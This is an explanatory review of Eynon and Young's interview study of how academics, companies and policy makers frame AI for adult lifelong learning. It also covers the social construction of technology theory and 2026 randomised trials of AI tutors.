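# Rebecca Eynon and Erin Young on how academia, industry and policy construct AI

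## How the study was done

Artificial intelligence (AI) in education covers software that teaches, recommends what to study next, or analyses how people learn. In *Methodology, Legend, and Rhetoric*, Eynon and Young (2020) asked what academics, companies and policy makers mean by "AI" when they discuss it as a tool for lifelong learning, and how those understandings might shape the products adults use. From 34 interviews, they concluded that academics treated AI as a method for studying and improving learning, while companies treated it as a popular story with enough truth to help sell workable products. Policy makers, they found, used it to signal a modern education system. They also argued that the companies' version was gaining the most power.

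Rebecca Eynon works on the links between social inequality, learning and technology. When the paper came out, she was an associate professor at Oxford, jointly in the Department of Education and the Oxford Internet Institute. She is now Professor of Education, the Internet and Society, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Rebecca Eynon* page. Erin Young was then finishing an Oxford doctorate on how people from different disciplines work together, and was also a research fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. She is now Head of Innovation and Technology Policy at the Institute of Directors (IoD), a British association of company directors, according to the IoD's *Dr. Erin Young* page.

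### Why lifelong learning

In this study, lifelong learning mainly means adult, workplace and informal learning. Governments had presented AI both as the reason adults would have to retrain, because it would change or remove their work, and as the means of teaching them. *Understanding the potential of AI for lifelong learning* (Eynon, Davies and Salveson, 2018), an early post from the same project, described how the advances that promised to speed up human learning also made people worry that they must keep learning to "robot proof" themselves. Singapore had set up its SkillsFuture programme in 2015 to retrain existing workers, and campaigners in Britain were pressing for a revival of adult education. *How AI works* (Palenski, Hills and colleagues, 2024), a later article with Eynon among its authors, describes policies that still present AI as both the motive for lifelong learning and a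 way to deliver it.

Eynon and Young mostly left schools out for practical reasons. Other researchers had already written a lot about AI in schools, policy for adults has a different focus, and AI for learning is harder to design without a set curriculum. A program that drills fractions, for example, has limited content and a known end point, which a program for a 45-year-old who wants to change trades would lack.

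The academics in the study belong to a field much older than the excitement of the late 2010s. Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED) grew out of the computer-assisted instruction and intelligent tutoring systems of the 1960s and 1970s (Williamson and Eynon, 2020, *Historical threads, missing links, and future directions in AI in education*). An intelligent tutoring system is software that teaches a skill and adapts to what the learner does. The field got its own journal in 1989 and an international society in 1993. Its members have built tools for classrooms and used AI to understand and measure learning. In the journal's second issue, Schank and Edelson wrote that AI people were "in a unique position to improve education". Their institute had money from a consulting firm and from the US Defense Department's research agency, so commercial and government interest in the field is not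 new.

AI researchers first tried to encode human reasoning, then the rules that experts follow. After about 2010, most AI work turned to systems that learn patterns from very large datasets. By then, a neighbouring group of researchers had spent several years mining the records of students' use of educational software. Periods of enthusiasm alternated with AI winters, when interest and funding collapsed after inflated expectations.

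### The theory, by way of the bicycle

Eynon and Young analysed their interviews using the social construction of technology (SCOT), the theory that social groups, as well as technical logic, determine what a technology is and what it becomes. Pinch and Bijker (1984) set out the theory in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, using the history of the bicycle as an example.

Pinch and Bijker wanted to know who dealt with the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing, in its day, and what each of them took it to be. Its rider sat almost directly over a huge front wheel and turned it with pedals fixed to the hub. In hindsight it looks like a clumsy first attempt at the modern bicycle.

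A relevant social group, in their sense, is a set of people who all attach the same meanings to an artefact. The Ordinary's riders were "young men of means and nerve" who rode mainly for sport. Women formed a separate group because custom kept them off the Ordinary but allowed them tricycles. In 1885, one magazine adviser told a young lady that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Opponents who threw stones at riders and thrust sticks into their wheels also count, since they plainly had a view of what a bicycle was. The analyst has to decide where one group ends and the next begins, and should split a group whose members turn out to see the artefact differently.

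A technology has interpretative flexibility when it can mean different things to different groups. Athletic young men saw the Ordinary bicycle as what Pinch and Bijker call the "macho machine", fast and impressive. Women and elderly men saw it as the "unsafe machine", liable to pitch its rider over the handlebars when the front wheel hit a stone. Builders who wanted speed made the front wheel bigger. The pedals were fixed to this wheel, so speed equalled its rate of turning multiplied by its radius (*v* = *ωr*), and a rider who could not pedal any faster could go faster only on a bigger one. The Rudge Ordinary of 1892 had a 56-inch wheel, which travelled about four and a half metres with each turn of the pedals. Builders who saw danger as the problem lowered the front wheel or moved the saddle back, producing machines such as the Xtraordinary of 1878 and Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879.

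Pinch and Bijker rely heavily on those diverging designs because of a point made by the sociologist Michael Mulkay. He had observed that it is easy to show that the social meaning of television varies with its setting, but much harder to show that what counts as a *working* television set varies too. Pinch and Bijker respond with the example of different bicycles built to solve different groups' problems.

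Closure is the point at which competing meanings give way to one and the design settles. Pinch and Bijker's example is the air tyre, which Dunlop and its other champions offered as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists on high wheels did not think vibration was a problem, most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, and the public found it funny. When air tyres were first fitted to a racing bicycle, the crowd laughed until it outpaced all its rivals. Soon no serious racer would compete on anything else. The tyre had won over the cyclists and the public as a way to go as fast as possible, rather than as the cure for vibration its promoters had offered. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem. They also describe rhetorical closure, in which somebody declares the problem solved. The makers of the Facile bicycle did this when they advertised "almost absolute safety",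 although engineers knew that the machine's height and forward seat were risky.

Eynon and Young began each interview by discussing the blurred line between AI and other educational technology, and the various definitions of lifelong learning. Pinch and Bijker propose the amount of explaining people have to do as a rough gauge of how settled a technology is, and by that gauge AI for lifelong learning is still unsettled. Their example is the safety bicycle, ancestor of the modern one, which took nineteen years to settle, from 1879 to 1898. By the end, nobody needed to explain that the name meant low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres.

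Eynon and Young's paper relies mainly on the technological frame, a concept Bijker later added to the theory, in 1995. Klein and Kleinman (2002) explain this addition in *The Social Construction of Technology*, a review that is otherwise quite critical of SCOT, chiefly for neglecting power. A frame is a group's shared way of understanding a technology. It can include goals, key problems, current theories, rules of thumb, ways of testing and model examples, and it makes some courses of action obvious to the group's members and others unavailable to them. Racing cyclists, for instance, wanted speed and tested bicycles on the track. Eynon and Young describe three such frames, which they call "methodology", "legend" and "rhetoric".

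Researchers who use SCOT trace how people make technology, without taking a position on what technology is or judging which frame is correct. Bijker (2010), in *How is technology made?*, calls this approach relativist only in method.

This approach is harder to apply to AI than to the bicycle. Everyone who argued about the Ordinary bicycle could point at the same machine, but "AI" is a label for many techniques. An academic who describes a tutoring system and a manager who describes software for recommending workplace courses may have different programs in mind. Part of the disagreement in the interviews could therefore come from people talking about different objects, rather than interpreting the same object differently. Eynon and Young allow for this, and follow Bijker in holding that what people take to be one thing can contain several artefacts. That seems fair, but it makes differences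 of meaning easier to find than they were in the bicycle case.

### Interviews and documents

Eynon and Young interviewed 12 people from academia, 12 from industry and 10 from policy and government. They sampled purposively, which means that they picked people for what they could contribute, in this case for their prominence in AI and lifelong learning, and did not draw them at random. They then sorted the interviewees by current job:

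| Group | UK | US | Europe | International | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 5 | 5 | 2 | n/a | 12 |
| Industry | 3 | 7 | 2 | n/a | 12 |
| Policy | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The international policy group includes people at bodies such as the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that compares their economies and school systems. Eynon and Young also mention participants in Australia, but their table has no row for that country.

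The interviews were semi-structured, which means the interviewer brought a set of topics but let the conversation go beyond them, and took place in person or by video. Questions covered how the field had changed over two decades, which uses of AI for lifelong learning looked most promising, how far anyone had realised them, and who was leading the work. Eynon and Young recorded and transcribed the interviews, then did several rounds of thematic coding, labelling passages by theme and revising the labels as patterns became clearer. In later rounds they refined the themes and tried out alternative explanations. They also read policy documents, articles and company websites, partly to understand each group better and partly to test propositions from the interviews. They do not say how many documents they read or report any measure of agreement between coders.

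The Google.org Charitable Giving Fund of Tides Foundation funded the study. Google.org is Google's philanthropic arm. Eynon and Young declared no potential conflicts of interest.

### What the design can support

Thirty-four long interviews are a good way to find out how people in a field think and argue. They cannot show how common a view is, so turning the answers into percentages would be of little use.

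Eynon and Young chose academia, industry and government as the central stakeholders in advance, and expected them to differ. Bijker's procedure is instead to "roll a snowball", asking a few people which groups matter, then asking those groups, until no new names come up. Klein and Kleinman would not necessarily object to choosing groups in advance, since they defend starting from categories that have proved useful before, and they point out that a snowball can miss groups whom others have shut out. But the design cannot establish that sector is the best way to group people. Some interviewees had worked in more than one sector, and the academics disagreed among themselves about how people learn.

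Nobody in the sample spoke for learners, teachers, or the employers who pay for training. Selecting participants for their prominence was also unlikely to include people who have considered AI for learning and rejected it. Eynon and Young know that groups are missing, and they recommend bringing more of them into the debate.

Seven of the 12 industry interviewees worked in the United States, while the policy group included no Americans, and its national policy makers were all from the UK. A contrast between "industry" and "policy" is therefore partly a contrast between American companies and British officials. Eynon and Young defend this by arguing that education technology has a strong global network in which all of these people take part. This is probably true for ideas and sales talk, but the argument is weaker for public spending and regulation, which vary greatly between countries. Eynon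 and Young limit their firmest statement about policy to Britain.

Mulkay's point about television also applies here. To match the bicycle case, the study would have to show that different frames produced different software. Its evidence on design comes mostly from what interviewees said about their own and each other's products, supplemented by company websites. Eynon and Young did not examine how the products worked internally or watch anyone learn with them.

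In a companion article, *The Mobilisation of AI in Education*, Davies, Eynon and Salveson (2020) mapped the organisations that promote AI in education, using web searches and 20 expert interviews from a larger project on AI and lifelong learning. They describe their sample in nearly the same words as Eynon and Young, so the two sets of interviewees very likely overlap, and agreement between the papers is not independent confirmation.

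Eynon and Young describe their work as cross-sectional, meaning that it captures one moment, but they give no dates for the interviews. The 2018 post shows that the project was already under way that June. *Science, Technology, & Human Values* accepted Eynon and Young's paper on 23 January 2020, published it online on 17 February and printed it in a 2021 issue. The online publication came almost three years before the launch of ChatGPT, which Shi, Selwyn and colleagues date to November 2022 in *Toward a sociology of education and artificial intelligence*. When the company interviewees talked about AI products for adults, they mostly meant tutoring systems for particular skills and software that recommended courses.

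## What AI meant to academics, companies and policy makers

Many of the people Eynon and Young interviewed knew that "AI" was a loose label. C2 (C stands for companies, P for policy and A for academia) called it a "suitcase term" that people take for one thing because they have one word for it, and P3 said that "it depends how you define AI". The interviewees differed more sharply over what AI was for and how to tell whether it had worked.

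In an invented example, a warehouse supervisor in her forties, whose employer is bringing in robots, decides to retrain as a bookkeeper. She has a phone and a few free hours each evening, and she has not studied since school.

### A way to find out how people learn

The academics saw AI as a set of techniques for studying learning and improving teaching. These aims go together because anybody who writes a program to teach bookkeeping, for example, has to spell out what the subject consists of, what beginners get wrong and how a teacher should respond, and can then check those ideas against what learners do. Rose Luckin and colleagues, whose 2016 overview of the field Eynon and Young draw on, wrote of opening up the "black box of learning". Eynon and Young call this frame "methodology", a word that Kaska Porayska-Pomsta, another researcher, had already used in the title of a 2016 article.

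Luckin and colleagues describe three core models in such systems. The domain model represents the subject. For double-entry bookkeeping, it would include the rule that every transaction changes at least two accounts and that debits must equal credits. The learner model estimates what one person knows and misunderstands. The pedagogical model determines how the program teaches, such as whether it responds to a mistake with a hint, a worked example or another problem.

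Suppose the supervisor records a customer's payment as a credit to the business's bank account. The payment should be a debit in the business's books, but the mistake is natural because her own bank statement calls incoming money a credit. A program with a good learner model could match her answer to this known misconception. It could also keep a running estimate of how likely she is to understand the rule. Say the estimate starts at 40 per cent. People who understand the rule answer a certain question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and people who don't understand it guess correctly 20 per cent of the time. If she gets it right, the estimate rises to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 75 per cent. If she gets it wrong, the estimate falls to about 8 per cent, and the program explains the rule before moving on.

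A3 described work in which AI techniques model a learner's knowledge and misconceptions, then select suitable material. A3 added that some systems use a predictive model instead. Researchers have also tried to model learners' emotions, social situation and awareness of their own thinking.

These academics thought the educational aim had to come before the technique. A9 wanted AI to sit inside a "pedagogically valuable learning design", so that students would be doing something worthwhile in itself. A4 said that the oldest question in education was what kinds of learners "we are trying to create", and that people would write an AI for passing high-stakes tests if that was their goal. The academics also had several goals for adults. A11 imagined a learner naming a broad objective, such as a bookkeeping job, and a system assembling a sequence of courses to fit her profile. A5 thought the real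 challenge was to help people study and manage their own learning, and expected this to take much longer than building systems for particular skills that many people need.

They disagreed about teaching. A7 complained that the field had taken only an "instructionalist, 'spoon-feeding' approach" from all the pedagogy available. Such a program presents the material in prepared steps and checks that the learner has absorbed each one. Rismanchian and Doroudi, in *Learning by Co-constructing with Stupid (but Useful) Generative AI*, describe a long-running opposition between instructionism and constructionism. Constructionism, associated with the computer scientist Seymour Papert, is the view that people learn best by making things. An instructionist tutor would drill the supervisor on journal entries until she got them right, while a constructionist might have her set up the accounts for a friend's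 market stall and work out why they don't balance.

The Oxford Internet Institute's page for its 2022–2023 project, *AI, work and mediating the risks of automation*, gives A7 some support. It describes the field as traditionally treating learning as the acquisition of skills, typically one to one with a piece of software, and warns that this neglects how people can build new knowledge with AI. Eynon belongs to the same institute, so this is hardly independent support. Spoon-feeding also has some merit when a subject has right answers and the learner can study only in the evenings.

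Eynon and Young found that most of the field favoured approaches centred on the individual learner. They argue that disagreement over this does not change how the field frames AI, because both sides agree that some theory of teaching must come first. That is a fair reading of the quotations they print.

The academics' position had a weakness, because very few of their designs reached ordinary learners. Eynon and Young attributed this limited reach to the designs' complexity and to poor connections with industry and practice. A10 was not sure what impact academics could have "without having ties to the industry". Some academics already had such ties. For example, the education company Pearson published the Luckin overview.

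### A product that works and pays

Commercial constraints limited the AI that companies could develop. C2's firm could not run for free, so it decided at the start to make something "good enough to charge for". It did this by "reducing the scope" of what it attempted and then building "stepping-stones towards the larger goals". C3 said that a good AI-based assessment took more time and money than the company had, so what it released would not be cutting edge. C5 said that a company's research always needed some commercial product behind it, which limited what researchers could do.

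People in industry saw AI as a popular old story with enough technical truth in it to be useful, so Eynon and Young labelled this view "legend". They found that two kinds of product were the most popular.

Like the academic systems, commercial tutoring systems taught particular new skills, but they adapted to groups of learners who behaved alike rather than to individuals. In the bookkeeping example, the software might group the supervisor with people who skip the videos and fail the first quiz, then give her the lesson that has helped most of them, without needing to work out why she confuses debits with credits.

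Content recommenders, used mostly in workplaces, helped people choose from more courses, videos and articles than anyone could look through. A recommender might suggest a spreadsheet course to a supervisor in an accounts office because other people in the office had finished it. This, too, takes no careful model of the learner or the subject. Eynon and Young describe the AI in both kinds of product as relatively "simplistic", and see that as a deliberate choice which made the products reliable and kept costs down.

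C7 described the job as picking things that a machine learning model can optimise, then hoping that some are also things "that someone will pay money for". C2 considered performance metrics a good measure of how the firm was doing and revenue "the best version", because people pay for a good product that they appreciate. C12 took a similar view of the whole market, saying that if people wanted to pay for other things, those things would exist.

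This is a serious argument, because a customer who keeps paying has decided that a product is worth the money, which is more than a small university trial can establish. But it works only if the buyer can tell whether anybody is learning. A1, an academic, pointed out that people who don't know what a product should do are slow to notice that it isn't doing it. The supervisor could enjoy a course, renew her subscription and still be unable to close the books at the end of a month. In workplace training, the employer also often pays while somebody else learns.

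Eynon and Young suggest that only systems that can make a profit get built. They think this mostly produces software for narrow tasks and "just-in-time" learning for work. The inference is plausible, but they did not count the products on sale.

Some of the sharpest criticism of the industry came from inside it. C3 said that people who arrived with strong AI skills "don't have any understanding of learning and teaching". C7 saw a tendency, especially in the parts of the business that relied most on AI, to ignore research on learning and treat education like ad targeting or e-commerce. An academic, A3, complained of "huge naivety" among newcomers who thought education was simple. Professional rivalry could explain A3's complaint but not C3's and C7's, since they worked in the industry themselves.

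C3 wanted teams in which an educator would set out the teaching problem and an AI specialist would work out how to help. C4 observed that companies now had data on learners that academics struggled to get, and wanted more of it made available for research. So the people in this group cared about learning, but their companies had no commercial reason to make advancing learning theory a goal.

### A modern education system

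The policy makers said more about why adults needed to learn than about what AI could do for them. P3 described a global push to "re-skill, up-skill" and to invest in lifelong learning, then added, "or at least this is what is being said". P4 thought that AI was likely to make highly skilled people far more powerful and leave others further behind, depending on government policy. That risk is the best reason for governments to be involved in adult learning, because without them workers can retrain only if they or their employers can pay.

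P4 saw "huge potential" in AI for learning, and P6 could imagine using it to understand what motivates adults and tailor their material. But P6 also said that technology was "not a silver bullet", and that its benefits would be limited if adult education stayed as it was and the government's efforts remained uncoordinated. For example, even an excellent AI bookkeeping tutor would be of little use to someone who lives far from any college that offers the exam.

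Little was happening in practice, and P2 said "there isn't much policy around it." P1 thought that "nearly all the oomph" came from people outside government and that AI in education was not very high on the government's agenda. P4 said that the health sector spent 16 or 17 times as much as education on research, innovation and technology, a figure that Eynon and Young report without a source. P4 also said "we have no idea" how to deal with big data in education, or how to balance analysing learners' data against protecting their privacy. Eynon and Young conclude that policy makers lacked the expertise to decide how, or why, to use AI for learning.

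Eynon and Young call the policy frame "rhetoric" because, in their account, governments invoked AI to signal a forward-looking education system while doing little to shape it through spending or regulation. Their examples from abroad are a US research programme that had made some investments in AI for schools and China's heavy spending on AI in school education. These fit the account poorly, because neither concerns adults and China's spending goes well beyond rhetoric. Eynon and Young are careful to claim only that "in Britain, at least," the rhetoric was often much stronger than the reality.

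The interviews are weaker evidence for the policy frame, "rhetoric", than for the other two. The academics would probably accept "methodology" as a description of their work, and several company staff said openly that AI was partly a marketing term. But none of the policy makers whom Eynon and Young quoted described AI as a way to look modern. P6 was sceptical of technology, and P1, P2 and P4 were frank about how little government had done. "Rhetoric" seems more like Eynon and Young's judgement of how governments behave, based on the gap between policy documents and practice, than a view the policy makers shared. That judgement may well be right.

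### The frames side by side

| Group | What AI is | What it is for | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Techniques for modelling and supporting learning | Understanding how people learn and improving teaching | Better learning, and better knowledge of how it happens |
| Companies | A popular story with some technical truth in it | Selling reliable products to a large market | System performance, satisfied customers and revenue |
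| Policy makers | A sign of a modern education system | Preparing workers for automation | Economic results |

Eynon and Young quote no policy maker on how to tell whether AI for learning has worked. Many of the policy documents they read link learning to economic outcomes.

In the invented example, an academic team might build a double-entry tutor, try two kinds of hint on 200 learners, and test them a month later on new transactions. A company might sell a six-week course by subscription. It would leave out whatever the software handled badly, such as deciding when a customer's debt can't be recovered, and track how many learners finished and renewed. A ministry might pay for the supervisor's place at a college, mention AI tutors in its skills strategy, and check whether she had a job six months later.

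Each could succeed by its own standard without meeting the others'. The experiment could produce a good paper about a tutor she never gets to use. The course could make money even if she forgot most of it, and the college place could get her a job with no AI involved.

### Are there really three groups?

A later review gives some reason to doubt that academics all frame AI the same way. In 2022 Palenski and colleagues searched five databases for peer-reviewed work on AI and adult learning outside schools and universities. They started with 1,457 articles and kept 49, which they sorted by how the researchers thought AI "worked".

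In 25 of the papers, AI was a means to efficiency. The researchers mostly treated learning as individuals acquiring skills, and many studied tutoring systems for purposes such as naval training and adult literacy. A common justification was that software would take over routine teaching and free human teachers for harder work. Palenski and colleagues found no empirical data behind this claim.

Another 18 papers presented AI as a colleague or partner, and drew on theories that people learn from and with others. In 1998, one team proposed letting users of a recommendation system inspect and correct the program's model of them. The supervisor could then tell the software that she already understood invoices from her years in the warehouse.

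The remaining six, all published since 2018, treated AI as one part of a wider change in people and their surroundings. In one study of language learning, the researchers left the robot's role open. It could be an interviewer, narrator, facilitator or conversation partner, and teachers and learners had a say in how to use it.

These numbers are a poor guide to how common each view is among academics. The researchers came from engineering, computer science and business studies as well as the learning sciences, while Eynon and Young's account of academia focuses on the specialist field of AI in education. Palenski and colleagues also searched for terms such as "sociomaterial" and "posthuman", which would tend to bring in theoretical papers.

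The research settings fit the original scheme less well. Eynon and Young contrasted academics, who thought about learning across contexts and stages of life, with companies, which concentrated on work. But workplaces are the main setting in both the efficiency papers and the partner papers. A researcher who wants an AI tutor to train staff faster seems closer to C2 than to A7. Academia should probably be split into at least two groups under Pinch and Bijker's test.

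Industry, which Eynon and Young treat as a single group, may also need dividing. In their history of the field, Williamson and Eynon count education technology firms and global technology corporations as separate strands. A start-up that depends on course fees has to please the supervisor or her employer fairly soon, whereas a corporation with many other sources of income can wait and may have other reasons for being in education.

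Ben Williamson's January 2026 blog post, *Constructing AI in education*, builds on Eynon and Young's approach. According to OLDaily (2026), a newsletter about learning technology, the post describes how government agencies, education leaders, advocates, "AIEd evangelizers", abolitionists and others frame AI. Including abolitionists usefully fills one of the gaps in Eynon and Young's sample. Williamson himself prefers to frame AI in education as a "public problem" rather than as entirely positive.

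Stephen Downes (2026), who writes the newsletter, thought the taxonomy "a pretty good one" but called the choice between a public problem and an entirely positive development a false dilemma, because most types of AI fall somewhere in between. This seems a little unfair to Williamson, because people can treat something as a public problem, meaning a matter for public argument, and still think much of it is good.

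Downes also objects that the scheme over-generalises what "AI" means. This objection is stronger, because Eynon and Young's interviewees may also have had different programs in mind. A3 doubted that big technology companies' deep learning models were good enough for effective teaching, while C2 was defending a modest product that people would pay for. Eynon and Young could have tested whether the interviewees disagreed by showing them all the same AI bookkeeping tutor and asking each of them what it was for.

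## Hype and the influence of companies

The academics Eynon and Young interviewed liked the new attention and the money it might bring, but distrusted the hype. A2 recalled that AI had been "the great new thing" in the 1970s and 1980s, then fell out of favor, and was now "flavor of the month again". The academics worried that another AI winter would follow. A1 said a customer let down by one product could decide that "AI can't do anything". Researchers who had never sold anything would then lose funding along with the company.

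People in industry were more relaxed about the hype. C5 thought there was a basis for the excitement "even if it's hype", because better algorithms and more data were producing real results. C10 said companies used AI "as a marketing term versus what it's actually able to do". C1 admitted their own firm talked about AI partly for marketing, and C7 called the personalisation in some products "lipstick on various pigs".

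C5 and C10 could both be right, because C5 was talking about the technology and C10 about the label. A company could call a simple course recommender "AI" and benefit from the prestige of advances the recommender doesn't use.

Eynon and Young warned that the companies' version of AI might turn "from legend to myth" if it lasted. They didn't explain how to recognise a myth, but a reasonable test is whether the products help people learn what the sellers say they will.

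### No winter so far

No AI winter had come by December 2026. Contractor and Reyes (2026) report in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users, that people of college age send nearly half of its messages, and that more than a quarter of those messages relate to learning.

So C5 was right about the technology, but it has since overtaken the narrow products that companies were selling at the time. C2's firm had to reduce the scope of its system to make something that worked. *StudentBench* (2026), apparently from a company called Handshake AI, built each of its AI tutors from a general-purpose model and two prompts, one for planning lessons and writing problems and one for live tutoring. It randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for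 the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school.

The warehouse supervisor from the earlier example could now ask a chatbot why her bank calls incoming money a credit when her books call it a debit. A3 doubted that big companies' deep learning models could drive effective teaching, which was reasonable before 2020 but looks dated now. But the academics feared a winter for their own field, and a boom in general-purpose AI doesn't guarantee work for specialists in tutoring systems. It could even make some of their hand-built models of learners unnecessary.

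### AI tutors in classrooms

Good tutoring under test conditions may still achieve little in an ordinary course. Three randomised trials published in 2026 had very different results.

The most favourable evidence is in Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which covers 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions instead of giving answers. Those classes were to use it in half their lessons for eight weeks, while the others had ordinary lessons. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher introduced each topic and led a discussion afterwards.

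On tests from an outside body, Oxford MeasurEd, the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Students who were already good at maths gained most. Since the comparison classes carried on as usual, the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of working in pairs on a computer in a carefully planned lesson.

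Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. In each school, they randomly picked one or two of the three grades to practise on Khan Academy, a non-profit learning website, during daily remedial maths sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and would coach students without giving them answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which often included other maths software. The Khan Academy grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, which would move a middling student up by two or three percentiles.

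Oreopoulos and Low think the tutor may have added little, because practice on the same website without AI appears to produce similar gains. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial because no group in Tennessee used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it relies on other researchers' non-randomised estimates. But the message logs also support their view. Almost every student tried the tutor at least once, yet the typical student wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

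*The effects of course-integrated AI tutoring on student performance and engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at a university, the only one of the three trials in which students with an AI tutor did worse.

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They count the work of Liu and colleagues among studies in which one tool was chosen centrally for everyone. In their own trial of 7,200 students in 55 classes, instructors designed AI for their own courses, and the researchers randomly decided who would introduce it immediately and who would wait a term. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations.

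A9, who wanted AI to be part of a sound learning design, would presumably approve. However, Li and colleagues did not test a ready-made tool against the instructors' designs, so their explanation depends on comparing different studies. The Sierra Leone study fits that explanation, since the teachers planned their own lessons. Contractor and Reyes's experiment fits less well. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed some of them to use an ordinary chatbot. Those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test without AI straight afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who asked the chatbot to explain things, but faded among those who had it write for them.

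Li and colleagues also found no detectable change in students' course ratings, even though exam scores rose. This counts against C2's view that revenue is the best measure of a product, because a company that tracked only customer satisfaction would have missed the improvement in learning.

### Adults at work

None of these trials concerns workplace learning, the focus of Eynon and Young's study. Schoolchildren have a timetable and a teacher who notices when they stop working. The supervisor has neither, so the low use of the tutor in Tennessee may be the most relevant finding for her. If students in a compulsory session rarely ask for help when they get something wrong, a tired adult at home may not ask either. But she chose to learn bookkeeping and her job depends on it, so she may be more motivated than they are.

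Contractor and Reyes review a few studies of whether people who use AI at work can later do better without it. In a study by Shen and Tamkin, software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did much worse on a later test without it than those who hadn't used AI. Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Both results are discouraging for somebody entering a new trade. But Cruces and colleagues found that adults with less education kept some of their gains when they no longer had AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found evidence consistent with learning among customer-support staff. These studies mostly look at people using AI to do a job, rather than in a course designed to teach one.

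### A company that measures learning

Google's trial is a clear exception to the commercial standard of success that Eynon and Young described. Its researchers registered their plan in advance, paid an outside body to set the tests and published the finding that weaker students gained less. They are running more trials in other countries. Google can afford such trials far more easily than C3's employer, which lacked the time and money to make a good AI-based assessment.

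The publicity around the trial was less careful. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, wrote on Google DeepMind's website that the gain represented roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. Converting the gain into years makes a modest-sounding number impressive because typical progress in low- and middle-income countries is slow. By the same conversion, the bottom of the confidence interval would be only six to nine weeks of progress. Ghahramani also compared the 69 per cent of students who met the target for use with the five per cent typical of voluntary educational technology, although the students in the trial used Gemini in lessons that their teachers had agreed to give.

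Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, also chose a flattering number. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he preferred to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, which is Oreopoulos and Low's estimate for a student who took part for the whole second year. The estimate is legitimate, but it is about twice the gain across everyone assigned to the program, and it doesn't show that the AI tutor caused the gain.

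AI tutors can help people learn, at least in some classrooms, but their promoters still tend to describe them in the most exciting terms.

### Why companies might get their way

Eynon and Young expected the companies' frame to become the most powerful, even if academics, companies and governments worked together more closely. They drew on earlier research which found that governments increasingly valued lifelong learning for economic reasons. Governments therefore tended to expect it to be paid for by individuals, who would get better jobs, or by employers, who would get better workers. This left unclear who had the authority to decide what adults should learn. If nobody else decides, companies do in practice, by building whatever they can sell to the largest market.

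C2 did not want responsibility for making education available to everyone, and said that whether people could afford to learn was a "governmental level problem" and "for society to solve". This is a fair position for a firm that has to charge its users, but if officials also leave the matter to the market, nobody takes responsibility for people who can't pay. Eynon and Young thought that academics specialising in AI in education were unlikely to correct this, because those academics were more concerned with how people learn than with what lifelong learning should be for.

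P3 gave the most direct account of lobbying. P3 said that big corporations had been "very active" in persuading decision makers, in rich and poor countries, that technology would solve problems of access and quality in education, and that countries often ended up "really wasting money". P3 wanted governments to have enough expertise to deal with companies constructively, and still thought industry had something to contribute.

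P3's testimony is serious and comes from someone in a position to know, but P3 was describing education reform in general and names no company, country or programme in the quotation. Eynon and Young report that only a minority of interviewees raised the worry about whose designs would win. For the rest of the argument they rely mostly on studies of schools, where companies and philanthropists had lobbied for reforms that created demand for commercial products. The corporations in P3's account can get meetings with ministers, which gives them a kind of power that the small firms in C2's account, struggling to cover their costs, do not have.

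### A map of the field

Davies, Eynon and Salveson tried to show who was promoting AI in education by building a knowledge graph, a network that records different kinds of relationship between its members. In such a graph, IBM "sells" Watson Tutor, while a university might "research" lifelong learning. They took the categories and search terms from their interviews, ran 21 searches on both Google and DuckDuckGo, and checked by hand which results belonged in the graph. Each relationship in the graph includes the address of a web page as evidence.

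The finished graph has 64 entities:

| Type of entity | Number |
|---|---|
| Education technology companies | 23 |
| Concepts | 9 |
| People | 8 |
| Policy bodies | 7 |
| Products | 7 |
| Academic institutions | 4 |
| Charities | 3 |
| Technology companies | 3 |

Excluding the concepts, people and products leaves 40 organisations, 26 of which are companies. Davies and colleagues see this as evidence of strong commercial influence. It shows that companies were prominent online, but they have good reasons to make themselves easy to find. Nine of the 21 searches also used the words "education", "edtech" or "education technology", which would tend to bring up firms that describe themselves that way. The count also gives every organisation equal weight, whether it is a start-up or a ministry.

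"Personalisation" had 26 links pointing to it, more than anything else in the graph. Davies and colleagues think the word was popular partly because it could mean different things to different people. Academics could use it to win grants, companies could use it to sell products, and charities could present personalised learning as a substitute for the private tutors that richer parents pay for. A programme at University College London gave a prize to Century Tech, a company selling personalised learning, and Davies and colleagues argue that such prizes lend a university's prestige to a product. At the time, nobody had independently tested the claims made for products like Century Tech's.

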